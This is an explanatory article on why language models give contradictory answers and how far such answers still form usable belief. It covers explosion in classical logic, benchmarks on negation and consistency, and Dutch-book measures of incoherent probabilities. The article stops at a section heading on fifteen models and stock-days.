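# Contradictory answers and coherent belief in language models

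## Belief sets, contradiction and triviality

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large quantity of writing to continue text. Companies offer these models as chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer people's questions. Most users read the replies as they would a person's, as a sign of what the respondent believes. It is hard to read them this way when a model's answers to logically related questions cannot all be true, which happens often. Computer scientists have counted such contradictions, placed imaginary bets against them and tried to train models to avoid them. Logicians have studied for much longer what follows from a set of claims that contradicts itself, and some theories in science and mathematics have taught people a great deal despite containing a contradiction. Both the research and these theories bear on the practical question of how far contradictory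 answers still form a body of belief that an observer can use.

### One model, many sessions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, using that sequence and its weights, which are numbers (often many billions of them) that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. A "yes" or "no" takes a few rounds of this. Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that asking a model a question amounts to asking which words are likely to come next, even after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

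A session is one conversation with a model. The model receives the earlier exchanges as part of its input, so an early answer can influence a later one. In a paper that Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes at length, the philosopher David Chalmers describes this mechanism as a thread. Different machines may compute successive replies, but the replies are connected because each machine receives the conversation so far. Separate sessions share the model's weights but no text, unless the product copies notes from one conversation into the next.

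Answers from separate sessions can disagree for several reasons. The simplest is chance. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.2, two fresh sessions with identical wording will disagree about a third of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). Always taking the most probable token removes this source of disagreement, but different wording or earlier conversation still changes the input, and so the probabilities. Sometimes the weights also differ. Congdon notes that some versions of GPT-5 route individual messages to different internal models according to properties of the prompt.

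A language model can give conflicting answers to related but distinct questions even when no randomness is involved. Asking whether codeine is an opioid and asking whether it can cause dependence start separate computations, and no step in either compares its result with the other's. When the answers are consistent, as they very often are, it is because training shaped the weights to produce consistent answers.

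### Answers, dispositions and beliefs

An answer is a single event, one piece of text in one session. A disposition to answer is a tendency that shows over many such events, for instance when the model replies "yes" in 95 of 100 sessions under ten different wordings. An observer cannot see the disposition directly and has to estimate it through elicitation, the procedure used to get answers from the model, which includes the wording of the prompt and the choice of session. A single answer is weak evidence about the disposition.

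The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two roles that most theorists give belief. A belief guides action, so a person who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella. It also serves as a fixed point in reasoning, something the person treats as true wherever it is relevant. A person can hold a belief without thinking about it at the time. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. This is a dispositional belief, whereas an active judgement is an occurrent one. Chalmers applies the distinction to neural networks, where momentary activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones.

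Dispositionalism, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes it, is the view that to believe something is to have a suitable suite of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. The suite for believing that codeine is an opioid would include answering "yes" when asked if it is one, warning a patient who already takes morphine, and listing codeine when asked for drugs that a customs officer might query. A model could have the first disposition without the others.

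Researchers dispute whether models believe anything. Goldstein and Levinstein, for example, try to refute several sceptical challenges. The dispute can stop other work before it starts. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) is a comic dialogue in which a speaker tries to present research on models' "beliefs", retreats to "probability distribution", then to "belief-like representation", then to "risk representations", and meets an objection each time. Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" avoids this dispute. A system has a quasi-belief that something is so if an observer can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of a system that believes it. Interpretivism, a philosophical position, offers the same condition as an account of belief itself. Chalmers only stipulates it as the definition of a new word, and leaves open whether the quasi-believer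 also believes.

The drawback, as Chalmers admits, is that even very simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A Roomba vacuum has a map of the apartment, so an observer can interpret it as believing that the apartment has a certain shape. Congdon raises a different objection. A single prompt to play a villain can immediately invert a model's quasi-beliefs, and he argues that a state so easily changed looks more like a prediction tied to its context than a state of mind.

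Contradictory answers also raise the question of whose quasi-beliefs they express. Chalmers's abstract for a Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the quasi-agents that people talk to as virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads. If that is right, "yes" in one session and "no" in another may come from two quasi-believers, neither of which has contradicted itself. This is a fair point about who is speaking, but it is little help to people who rely on the model, because they cannot choose which thread will reply when they open a new session. They need to know about the common source of the threads, the weights under ordinary conditions of use, and for that purpose it makes sense to pool answers from many sessions and attribute the collection to the model.

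### A contradiction in four answers

The following example is invented. Someone opens four fresh sessions with one model, puts one question in each, and gets these answers:

1. Codeine is an opioid: yes.
2. All opioids can cause dependence: yes.
3. Codeine can cause dependence: no.
4. Paris is in France: yes.

The third answer is false and the other three are true, but an observer can tell that something is wrong without knowing pharmacology, because the first three answers cannot all be true. Any two of those three are consistent. For example, a person who accepted only the second and third would conclude that codeine is not an opioid. A check that compares answers two at a time would therefore miss the inconsistency.

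The observer has already interpreted the model's answers in writing the list down. They have read "No" as a denial of the claim, not as a loose way of saying that short courses at normal doses are fairly safe. They have also assumed that "can cause dependence" means the same thing in the second session as in the third. These decisions matter a good deal with real models, since some apparent contradictions come only from how the observer reads the answers. In this example, we treat these decisions as settled.

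The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) surveys a tradition in which a belief set is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. Let A be the claims in the four answers, with the third written as "codeine cannot cause dependence", and let Cn(A) be everything that follows from A under some stated logic. Cn(A) is the belief set, and A is a belief base, a set of claims held independently, before anyone draws consequences from them.

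No person or model has thought through all the consequences of what it accepts, so a belief set is an idealisation. Isaac Levi, a founder of the field, explained it as everything a person is committed to believing, which is more than they actually believe. On that reading, someone who gives the first two answers is committed to believing that codeine causes dependence, whatever they say when asked.

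A set of claims is consistent if all of them can be true together. The four answers are inconsistent. A person's or model's stated probabilities are called coherent if at least one probability distribution fits them all. Stating 0.7 for rain tomorrow and 0.5 for no rain tomorrow is incoherent, since the two must add up to 1. People's stated probabilities are often incoherent too, as the speaker in the seminar dialogue protests. Usage of "coherence" varies. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, count logical norms as one kind of coherence norm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* uses the word for something weaker than consistency, the property of not containing every sentence. That property is more commonly called non-triviality. A theory or belief set is trivial if every claim follows from it.

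### Explosion

In classical logic, the standard logic of textbooks and most mathematics, every inconsistent belief set is trivial because any claim follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this rule explosion. Its proof uses only steps that most people accept without hesitation, although the rule looks like a trick at first.

Let D stand for "codeine can cause dependence" and S for "Paris is in Spain".

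1. Codeine is an opioid, and all opioids can cause dependence. These are the first two answers.
2. Therefore D.
3. Not D. This is the third answer.
4. From D, infer "D or S". If a claim is true, then a statement that at least one of two claims is true, and that includes it, is true as well.
5. From "D or S" and "not D", infer S. If at least one of two claims is true and the first is not, the second must be.

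It follows that Paris is in Spain. The derivation doesn't use the fourth answer, and any sentence could take the place of S. If S is "Paris is not in France", the same steps contradict the fourth answer, the only one unrelated to opioids. Asking more questions doesn't help, because classical consequence is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. The derivation would still work after a thousand more correct answers. The observer has to withdraw one of the first three answers or reason by a different logic.

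According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered this argument in the twelfth century, though it is now usually named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis. It rests on the idea that a conclusion follows from premises when the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false. D and "not D" cannot both be true, so they cannot both be true while "Paris is in Spain" is false, and the inference passes the test by default. Peter Abelard, a generation or so before William, had favoured another account, on which the sense of the premises must contain the sense of the conclusion. The inference fails on that account, because a pair of claims about codeine contains nothing about Spain. Logicians at Cologne in the late fifteenth century rejected the last step of the proof, and modern logics without explosion, called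 paraconsistent logics, have made such rejections precise.

Nobody who read the four codeine answers would conclude that Paris is in Spain, and the model would very probably not affirm it either. If asked in a fifth session, it would compute a reply from its weights and the question, without the codeine answers as inputs. Explosion therefore describes a model's behavior poorly. People also hold inconsistent beliefs without believing everything.

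The proof still matters, because an observer who wants to use the answers has to draw conclusions from them, and classical logic gives no reason to draw only the harmless ones. "Codeine is a drug that doctors should watch" and "Paris is in Spain" both follow by equally valid steps. An observer who accepts the first and rejects the second, as any sensible person would, is relying on some other principle, and we can ask what it is and how far it can be trusted.

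### The model that always answers yes

A second, hypothetical model answers "yes" to every question, including whether Paris is in France, whether it is in Spain, and whether it is not in France. This is what triviality would look like as behaviour. The model affirms every claim outright, so no choice of logic can make its belief set smaller.

The two models are very different to work with, but under classical logic they have the same belief set. The belief-revision entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is only one inconsistent belief set, the whole language, while there are many different inconsistent belief bases. Taking the classical consequences of inconsistent answers therefore erases every difference between one contradictory respondent and another. The useful information in the codeine answers is in the list itself, or in what follows from it under a logic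 that does not explode.

Non-triviality is still a very weak requirement, since a set that yields every claim but one meets it. Mesquita (2025), in *Toward a Stronger Constraint for Non-Trivial Inconsistent Theories*, discusses logicians who think the absence of explosion is too weak a requirement. It is plainly too weak for interpreting a model's answers. A model that answered by tossing a coin would deny about half the claims put to it, but no one could learn anything from its denials.

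A more useful standard counts a set of answers as a usable body of belief if it predicts the model's further answers and supports some conclusions while blocking others. The always-yes model meets the first condition, since its answers are fully predictable, but fails the second. The coin-tossing model fails the first. The codeine model is harder to place. An observer could confidently predict, with good reason, that it will deny that Paris is in Spain. The observer knows much less about its answers on dependence, because the third answer may have been a one-in-fifty accident or may be one the model gives nearly every time. Unlike triviality, usability therefore comes in degrees and can vary by subject, so a model's answers may be usable on geography but not on opioids.

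The example raises two questions. The first is how bad the contradictions are: how often they occur, how large they are when a model states probabilities, and how much of them comes from the model rather than from how the question was asked. The second is whether they spread. In logic, the second question is which conclusions an observer may still draw from the answers once they include a contradiction. In behaviour, it is whether a model that contradicts itself about codeine also makes mistakes about morphine, the dose to give a child, or an unrelated subject such as Paris. The two questions are separate, because a glaring contradiction can stay isolated and a slight one could in principle affect everything the model is asked to do.

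## Contradictions counted in yes-or-no answers

The most direct way to learn how often a model contradicts itself is to ask it yes-or-no questions about logically related claims and count the sets of answers that cannot all be true. Researchers start from one claim, write others that stand in a known logical relation to it, and ask the model about each, often in a separate session. They don't need to know the right answers, so the method also works on questions that experts have not settled. But a small change in wording can take the same model from almost no contradictions to contradicting itself most of the time, so researchers also have to decide which contradictions to attribute to the model rather than to the wording.

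### What a contradiction count measures

The claim "codeine can cause dependence" and its negation, "codeine cannot cause dependence", should get opposite answers. A paraphrase, such as "people can become dependent on codeine", should get the same answer as the original. A conjunction, such as "codeine is an opioid and morphine is an opioid", should get a "yes" only if both halves do. A model that accepts a set of claims should also answer "yes" to anything that follows from them, and the codeine answers failed this test. Researchers ran tests of this kind before ChatGPT existed. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) cites a 2021 journal article by Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*.

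The simplest way to count contradictions is to ask a model about both a claim and its negation. The two yes-or-no answers can form four pairs, and the table shows how each pair scores when the claim is true.

| Answer to the claim | Answer to its negation | Consistent? | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 2 of 2 |
| no | yes | yes | 0 of 2 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 of 2 |
| no | no | no | 1 of 2 |

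A model that got every question of this kind wrong would always give the answers in the second row and never contradict itself. The model that always answers "yes" would contradict itself every time and still get half its answers right. A good score on consistency therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on accuracy, or vice versa.

A model that always answers wrongly contradicts itself on conjunctions. "Paris is in France and Madrid is in Italy" is false, so the model affirms it, although it also denies that Paris is in France. To be consistent, a respondent with a completely false map of Europe must answer compound questions from that map too, and some of those answers will be true. Tests that combine claims are therefore harder to pass by accident.

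Accuracy scores set upper and lower limits on how often a model contradicts itself. When it contradicts itself on a claim and its exact negation, one answer is right and the other wrong. Suppose a model gets 90% of the plain questions right and 60% of the negated ones. For every 100 pairs, it gives 10 wrong answers to the plain questions and 40 to the negated ones, so at least 30 and at most 50 of the pairs are contradictory. These limits are useful because many studies report accuracy for each wording but do not count contradictory pairs.

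Of the two inconsistent rows, the one with two "no" answers can be less serious than the one with two "yes" answers. A "no" can mean either "that is false" or "I can't confirm that", and someone who answers "no" twice in the second sense has only declined to take a side. Some logics give such unconfirmed claims a separate truth value, but a yes-or-no count doesn't distinguish these answers from a flat contradiction.

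Some researchers replace the count with a graded score. *Maieutic Prompting* (2022) asks a model about a claim E and about its negation, and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answer "True" in each case:

belief in E = (p(True | E) − p(True | not E)) / (p(True | E) + p(True | not E))

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 for the claim and 0.1 for the negation, the score is 0.8. If it gives 0.9 to both or 0.05 to both, the score is 0. The score therefore doesn't distinguish "yes" to both from "no" to both, and each counts as an absence of belief.

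Testing whether a model accepts the consequences of its answers also requires deciding what to do when it rejects a premise. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) used a set of questions called Leap-of-Thought to test triples of the form A, "if A then B", and B. It counted a triple only when the model accepted both A and the conditional, and it scored logical coherence (consistency, in the terms used here) separately from accuracy. The exclusion is sensible, since a model that denies a premise isn't committed to the conclusion, but it also means that a model that rejects more conditionals is tested on fewer triples. Among the Claude models of that time, larger ones were somewhat more accurate and more consistent, but Claude 1.2 broke the trend and beat all the others on both measures. The paper warns that question answering gives only a narrow view of a model's beliefs, and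 that consistency found there may not carry over to other settings.

### Twenty-nine models and the word "not"

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words like "probably", "might" and "must". A typical prompt states that Savir must be at the party and asks whether he will probably be there. The 14,320 prompts cover thirteen patterns of inference, ten valid and three invalid. One invalid pattern goes from "Savir will probably come" and "Ashwin will probably come" to "Savir and Ashwin will probably both come". It is invalid because two events can each have a probability of 0.6 while the chance of both is well under a half.

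Hasan and colleagues asked about each inference in five question forms, each with an affirmative and a negated version, such as "Is it true that…?" and "Is it false that…?". They ran each prompt once, always took the most probable answer, and switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it. The results may not hold when models write out intermediate steps before answering, as many current ones do.

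Many of the smaller models gave answers that barely depended on the question. When the question was affirmative, Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, was right on 99.7% of the valid inferences and 3% of the invalid ones, because it answered "yes" to nearly everything. Its overall accuracy was still 54.8%. To expose such cases, the benchmark reports a "competence floor", the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" and its accuracy on questions whose right answer is "no". A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the best, Google's Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675.

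Negation lowered the scores further. Across all models, accuracy was between 67.6% and 71.4% on every form of the affirmative question. Four of the negated forms scored between 48.8% and 58.4%, and the fifth, "Does it not follow that…?", scored 29.2%. By the arithmetic above, the models contradicted themselves on at least about 38% of the pairs that combined "Does it follow" with "Does it not follow" (slightly less if we allow for the few answers that were neither "yes" nor "no"). Changing the people's names or the kind of event made far less difference. Accuracy varied by an average of 3.4 points across five activities.

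The word "not" seems to cause much of this by inviting a different reading. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Savir will probably come?" asks someone to agree that he will. The answer key is based on the literal reading, in which "yes" means it is incorrect that he will probably come. Hasan and colleagues noticed this ambiguity and tested it by comparing wordings. Averaged over all models, accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" and "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" and "not valid".

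The results for individual models are more informative than the average. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 17.5% with "not correct" or "not valid". Guessing would score 50%, so with the second wording the model was reliably giving the opposite of the marked answer. If we mark the same answers by the colloquial reading, the score becomes 82.5%, close to the model's score with the clear wording. The same change in marking raises Claude Opus 4.7's score from 20.8% to 79.2%, against 78.1% with the clear wording. Both models apparently judged the inferences in much the same way throughout and understood the question as most English speakers would. DeepSeek-R1 32B, by contrast, answered "yes" about 98% of the time to both wordings, so its answers don't track validity on any reading of "not".

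The same explanation fits questions worded "Does it not follow that…?" A model that treats this as another way of asking "Does it follow…?" will give the same answer to both. Because the correct answers are opposite, it will be right exactly half the time, however good its logic is. The benchmark lists scores in this form for the six models whose results changed most with the wording, and all six are between 0.50 and 0.53.

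Gemma 4 31B is the clearest case. It was almost always right when asked whether it is valid, or whether it is invalid, to draw a conclusion, but it was right only half the time when asked whether the same conclusion follows, or does not follow. Its accuracy on affirmative questions was about 98% across all forms, so nearly all the errors must have come from "Does it not follow". A researcher who used only the "valid" and "invalid" questions would have reported almost no contradictions, while one who used only the "follows" and "does not follow" questions would have reported contradictions on the great majority of inferences.

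The answer key also has a problem with the invalid inferences. From "Savir will probably come" and "Ashwin will probably come" it doesn't follow that both will probably come, but it doesn't follow that this is false either. If each is 95% likely to come, both probably will. A careful respondent limited to "yes" and "no" could reasonably answer "no" to both "Is it true that they will probably both come?" and "Is it false?", meaning each time that the premises don't settle it. The benchmark marks the second "no" as an error. Most of the stronger models have by far their lowest accuracy on these negated questions about invalid inferences (24.8% for Opus 4.7 and 37.2% for Gemma 4 31B), which lowers their competence floors. If we compute the floor from the affirmative questions alone, as Hasan and colleagues also did, 10 of the 29 models are above chance. Their scores, calculated from the benchmark's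 table, then run from about 0.65 to 0.98, with Opus 4.7 at 0.87. The headline result is therefore accurate for the small models but understates the best ones.

Negation doesn't explain every conflict. Told that Savir and Ashwin will probably both be at the party, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini agreed in 23% of cases that Savir probably would be and in 66% that Ashwin probably would. Both conclusions follow from the premise, and neither question contains a negation. Sonnet 4.6 rejected the step from "each is probable" to "both are probable" in 96.5% of cases when two people were going to one event, but in only 56.5% when one person was going to attend an event and also give a presentation. Someone who gives a presentation at an event is usually attending it, so the difference suggests that the plausibility of the conclusion influenced the model's judgement of whether it followed. The answers don't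 strictly contradict each other, since the two cases concern different claims.

A model can look much more consistent when the wording of the questions is held fixed. Hasan and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills that asked GPT-5 for numerical probabilities under a single prompt format and concluded that the model has a consistent internal picture of probability. That study used a different model, and both results may be right, since answers that agree under one way of asking can contradict each other when the way of asking changes.

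### Repeating "Madrid"

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) also tested negation with open questions in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing benchmarks covering facts, logical puzzles and images, producing 105,048 examples. They asked the model the original and negated questions separately and looked only at cases where the original answer was right. A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" should give a different answer to "What is *not* the capital of Spain?"

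All eight models often repeated their answers, with the share of repeats ranging from 37% for Gemma 3 27B to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model from Meta. Among recent commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated about 40% of its answers and GPT-5.6 Luna repeated 52%. When a model did change its answer, it nearly always chose something of the right kind, such as another city.

A model that answers "Madrid" in both sessions has literally said that Madrid is and is not the capital of Spain, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it believes both. If the model repeated "Madrid" because it was unsure of the capital, repetition should be most common where it was least confident in its first answer. Yoon and colleagues found the reverse, with the model repeating its original answer more often when it was more confident in it. This is what we'd expect if the strong association between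 Spain and Madrid overrode the word "not" in the question. Failing to process the question is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the model to follow instructions containing "not", but it is weak evidence about whether the model has conflicting beliefs about Spain.

The opposite result comes from a test in which "not" is much harder to interpret. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) uses logic programs, which are lists of rules of the form "this holds if that holds and the other does not". In these programs, "not" usually means that the claim cannot be proved, much as a court treats a defendant as innocent when the prosecution cannot prove guilt. Computer scientists have defined this kind of "not" in several ways, and the definitions lead to different conclusions when the rules are circular.

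In one of the examples, A holds if B does, B holds if C does not, C holds if D does not, and D holds if B does not. If B holds, then C must fail, so D must hold, so B must fail, which is a contradiction. If B fails, then C holds, so D fails, but D should hold whenever B fails. No assignment of true and false satisfies these four rules. A program that simply tries to prove A will run forever. Under a three-valued reading, A is undefined. Under a "credulous" reading, A is true if it is true in at least one acceptable assignment, so the answer is no because there are no acceptable assignments. Under a "skeptical" reading, A is true if it is true in every acceptable assignment, so the answer is yes because there are none in which it fails.

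Bao and colleagues generated 120 programs, wrote each one out in ordinary sentences, and told the model which of the four readings to use. The 600 prompts also included a condition with no instruction about the reading. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every instruction-following question right. An older reasoning model, o4-mini, got 94.8%, and most of its errors came where the right answer was "undefined". The three open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading. Each of them also changed its answer on more than half of the problems when only the order of the rules changed, which is very much like failing a paraphrase test.

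Claude Sonnet 5 took part in both studies. It repeated its answer to about four in ten simple negated questions, but applied four technical definitions of negation without an error. The second test supplied all the facts and an exact definition of "not", and it used rules about which the model had no prior opinion. It is fair to conclude that the best models can handle negation but don't always do so when a question is short and a familiar answer is readily available. Bao and colleagues tested reasoning from stated premises, so their results don't show that the models' answers about codeine or Spain are consistent. The results are more useful as evidence about the source of the errors in the other studies, where they strengthen the case for blaming the wording. Even when no reading of "not" was specified, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers on all 120 programs, which suggests a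 settled way of reading such rules.

### Answers that change as a conversation grows

Within one session, a model should revise its view when given new evidence and keep it when given gossip or an irrelevant story. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is built around this distinction. A count that treats every changed answer as a contradiction would penalise a model for revising its view in response to new evidence.

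Researchers have nonetheless found changes that are hard to justify as learning. Geng and colleagues (2025) report in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* that models' stated beliefs shift over long sessions of talking or reading, and that their behavior shifts in line with those beliefs. This is a bigger problem for an observer than a slip of wording, because a list of beliefs drawn up from fresh sessions may not describe the model an hour into a conversation.

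*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game like twenty questions to look for contradictions that build up over a session. One player secretly picks a number, and the other asks questions about it. A judge, which is a language model with written instructions, goes through the answers in order and tracks which numbers are still possible. It marks the conversation as inconsistent at the first answer that conflicts with what earlier answers implied, or when the implied number falls outside the permitted range. This catches contradictions that appear only when three or more answers are combined, like the one about codeine. The judge is also instructed to treat ambiguous steps as potential inconsistencies, which will tend to raise the count.

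Ability is another confounder. If a model first picks a wrong option and then reasons its way to the right one, its answers conflict only because it got better at the problem. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. The model can't improve its answer by switching, so researchers can test whether its choice stays consistent before and after the text continues, and can separate inconsistency from reasoning mistakes and from a preference for certain options.

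Tsujimura and colleagues found that making a model larger didn't improve consistency on its own, but further training on computer code and mathematical text did. The models with that extra training also made more logical errors, and the researchers conclude that belief consistency and superficial consistency are not necessarily directly linked. We should therefore be wary of judging how stable a model's beliefs are by counting its visible contradictions.

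### Moore's paradox

Counting contradictions misses conflicts between statements that can both be true. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it often rains without one's knowing, but is absurd to assert. Someone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it, then denies that belief in the second half of the sentence.

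Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on 200 sentences of this kind. Most of the work examines whether models recognise that such a sentence is odd when a character called Robin says it. The models largely did. They ranked these sentences below ordinary ones and above plain contradictions, as people do, and accepted them far more often when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. These tests don't measure whether the models' own beliefs conflict, because nobody asked the models what they believed.

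In one part of the study, Zheng and colleagues asked each model how likely Robin would be to make various statements in each of 12 situations. They then asked the reverse, how likely each situation was given what Robin had said. The two sets of answers should agree, since a listener should not infer a situation in which the speaker would never have made the statement. In one situation, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but still believes that it isn't. Most of the models judged that she would not say "it is safe, but I don't believe it is", but when told that she had said it, they accepted that situation as an explanation.

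Such mismatches became more frequent when the models reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, models accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations that their own earlier answers had excluded, depending on the model family. With reasoning, they accepted between 27% and 58%. In their reasoning, the models often named Moore's paradox and applied a rule about it, which may explain why they didn't connect it with their earlier answers about speakers. The conflict is between what a model expects of speakers and how it interprets them, so it gives little evidence about factual belief, but it does show that more reasoning doesn't automatically make a model's separate answers consistent.

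### Whales, hair and human consistency

Psychologists face similar difficulties with people and have had surprisingly little direct evidence that people hold inconsistent beliefs at one time. Research on conspiracy theories seemed to provide some when it found that people who agreed that Princess Diana was murdered were more likely to agree that she faked her own death. *Do Whales Have Hair?* (Sommer and Lombrozo, 2025) describes later work that traced this correlation almost entirely to people who rejected both claims, which is consistent because she could have died in an accident. *Beliefs & Action Selection* (MathPsych, 2026), a set of conference abstracts, describes a more careful test that adds exact negations, such as "Diana did not fake her own death". Combined with a reanalysis of eight studies with 8,590 participants, this test again found that belief in conspiracy theories goes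 with incoherent beliefs.

Sommer and Lombrozo looked for inconsistency in general knowledge using sets of three questions. In one set, the questions were whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. Many people are inclined to answer no, yes and yes, which cannot all be true. Half of the 500 participants got the questions in that order, so they answered the one about whales' hair before the other two could remind them of the relevant facts. The other half got them in reverse order. Everyone could answer "I don't know", and the researchers never counted a set containing that answer as inconsistent.

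In the first order 20.5% of participants gave inconsistent answers, and in the reverse order 8% did. The researchers then showed everyone their three answers together and let them revise. People with inconsistent answers were much more likely to do so, and about 70% of everyone who revised changed an answer that caused an inconsistency. The people with inconsistent answers evidently cared about consistency and had not noticed the problem before they saw their answers together.

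The second experiment, with 274 people, examined misread wording. Besides sets of questions like the whale one, it included sets designed to mislead, such as whether all ducks lay eggs, whether male ducks lay eggs, and whether male ducks are ducks. A person who answers yes, no and yes looks inconsistent, but has probably taken the first question to be about kinds of duck. Participants answered these sets inconsistently 37.7% of the time, against 21.9% for the whale-type sets. The researchers then asked them whether their answer or their reading of the question was at fault. Among those with inconsistent answers, 87% blamed their reading and 8% their answer on the duck-type sets, compared with 56% and 42% on the whale-type sets.

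Even when researchers choose questions to bring out a real conflict of belief, more than half of the people who contradict themselves attribute the contradiction to interpretation. Some of them may be making excuses. Sommer and Lombrozo cautiously count a contradiction as genuine only if the participant gave inconsistent answers, chose to revise them and attributed the inconsistency to the answers themselves. These participants made up 8% of the total, well under half of the raw rate. The raw rate is not an estimate of how often people contradict themselves in general, because the researchers picked questions that were likely to produce contradictions.

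Their explanation is that consistency takes work. There are far too many combinations of beliefs for anyone to check them all, so people correct only the conflicts among beliefs they have in mind at the same time. A model that answers the whale questions in three fresh sessions is in a more extreme position than the participants were, because it cannot see its earlier answers, while a person answering the third question has some chance of remembering the first.

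## Incoherent probabilities measured as a sure betting loss

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how strongly a model leans one way. If researchers ask for probabilities, they can see how badly two answers conflict. Probabilities of 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain are incoherent, but less so than 0.9 and 0.9. The size of the conflict is much harder to judge when a model has stated fourteen probabilities for events that overlap. Researchers have borrowed a measure for such cases from the theory of betting.

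### From bets to distances

Suppose a forecaster has to buy and sell tickets at the probabilities they state. A ticket on rain pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, so a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 should accept 0.70 as a fair price. If they also give no rain a probability of 0.5, a bettor can sell them a ticket on each outcome for a total of 1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the forecaster gets back 1 and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book.

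In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem that Andrews (2026) states as follows in *Revealed Rationality*: a finite list of probabilities avoids every Dutch book exactly when it is coherent. A list that passes this test would therefore pass any other test of its coherence. An observer can run the test without waiting to see how the events turn out.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a measure, which they call the arbitrage profit. It is the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor can guarantee by betting at the model's stated probabilities:

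ℓ(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the number of tickets the bettor buys on it, with a negative number for tickets sold. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The formula selects the bets that earn the most in their worst outcome. Total stakes are limited because a bettor with a Dutch book could otherwise keep doubling the profit by doubling every bet. In the rain example, the best strategy is to sell half a ticket on each event, which guarantees a profit of 0.10.

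The same number is also a distance. It equals the smallest change that would make the forecast coherent, if we measure a change by the largest shift in any one probability. The nearest coherent forecast to 0.7 and 0.5 is 0.6 and 0.4, and each number has to move by 0.10. In symbols, with π standing for a probability distribution over the outcomes:

ℓ(p) = min over π of [ max over i of | Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ πⱼ − pᵢ | ]

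No bets can guarantee a profit at coherent prices. If every stated price is within 0.10 of its counterpart in a coherent set, the differences can add at most 0.10 per unit staked, so the guaranteed profit per unit can't exceed the distance. By the minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, a bettor can always guarantee a profit per unit equal to the distance.

Andrews and Sarkar discuss an unusually incoherent set of answers about a stock's return on the next trading day. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, in units explained below, and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. In another session it gave 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. A bettor who trades at the model's probabilities can buy a ticket on each narrow range, sell one on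 the wide range, and keep the difference of 0.0334 whatever the return is. If the return falls in the wide range, the bettor collects 1 and owes 1, and if it falls outside, no ticket pays. With three tickets traded, the profit per unit staked is a third of 0.0334, or about 0.011. Raising each narrow probability by 0.011 and lowering the wide one by 0.011 would make the three probabilities consistent.

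Unlike triviality in classical logic, the arbitrage profit comes in degrees, so an observer who finds a Dutch book can also see how much of the forecast would have to change to make it coherent.

Forecasts can be terrible even when the profit is zero. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The measure also depends on which events an observer asks about. A probability of 0.7 for rain is coherent on its own, but may not be once the observer also asks for the probability of no rain. Adding events to a list can raise the profit but never lower it, so profits from different lists are not directly comparable.

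### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

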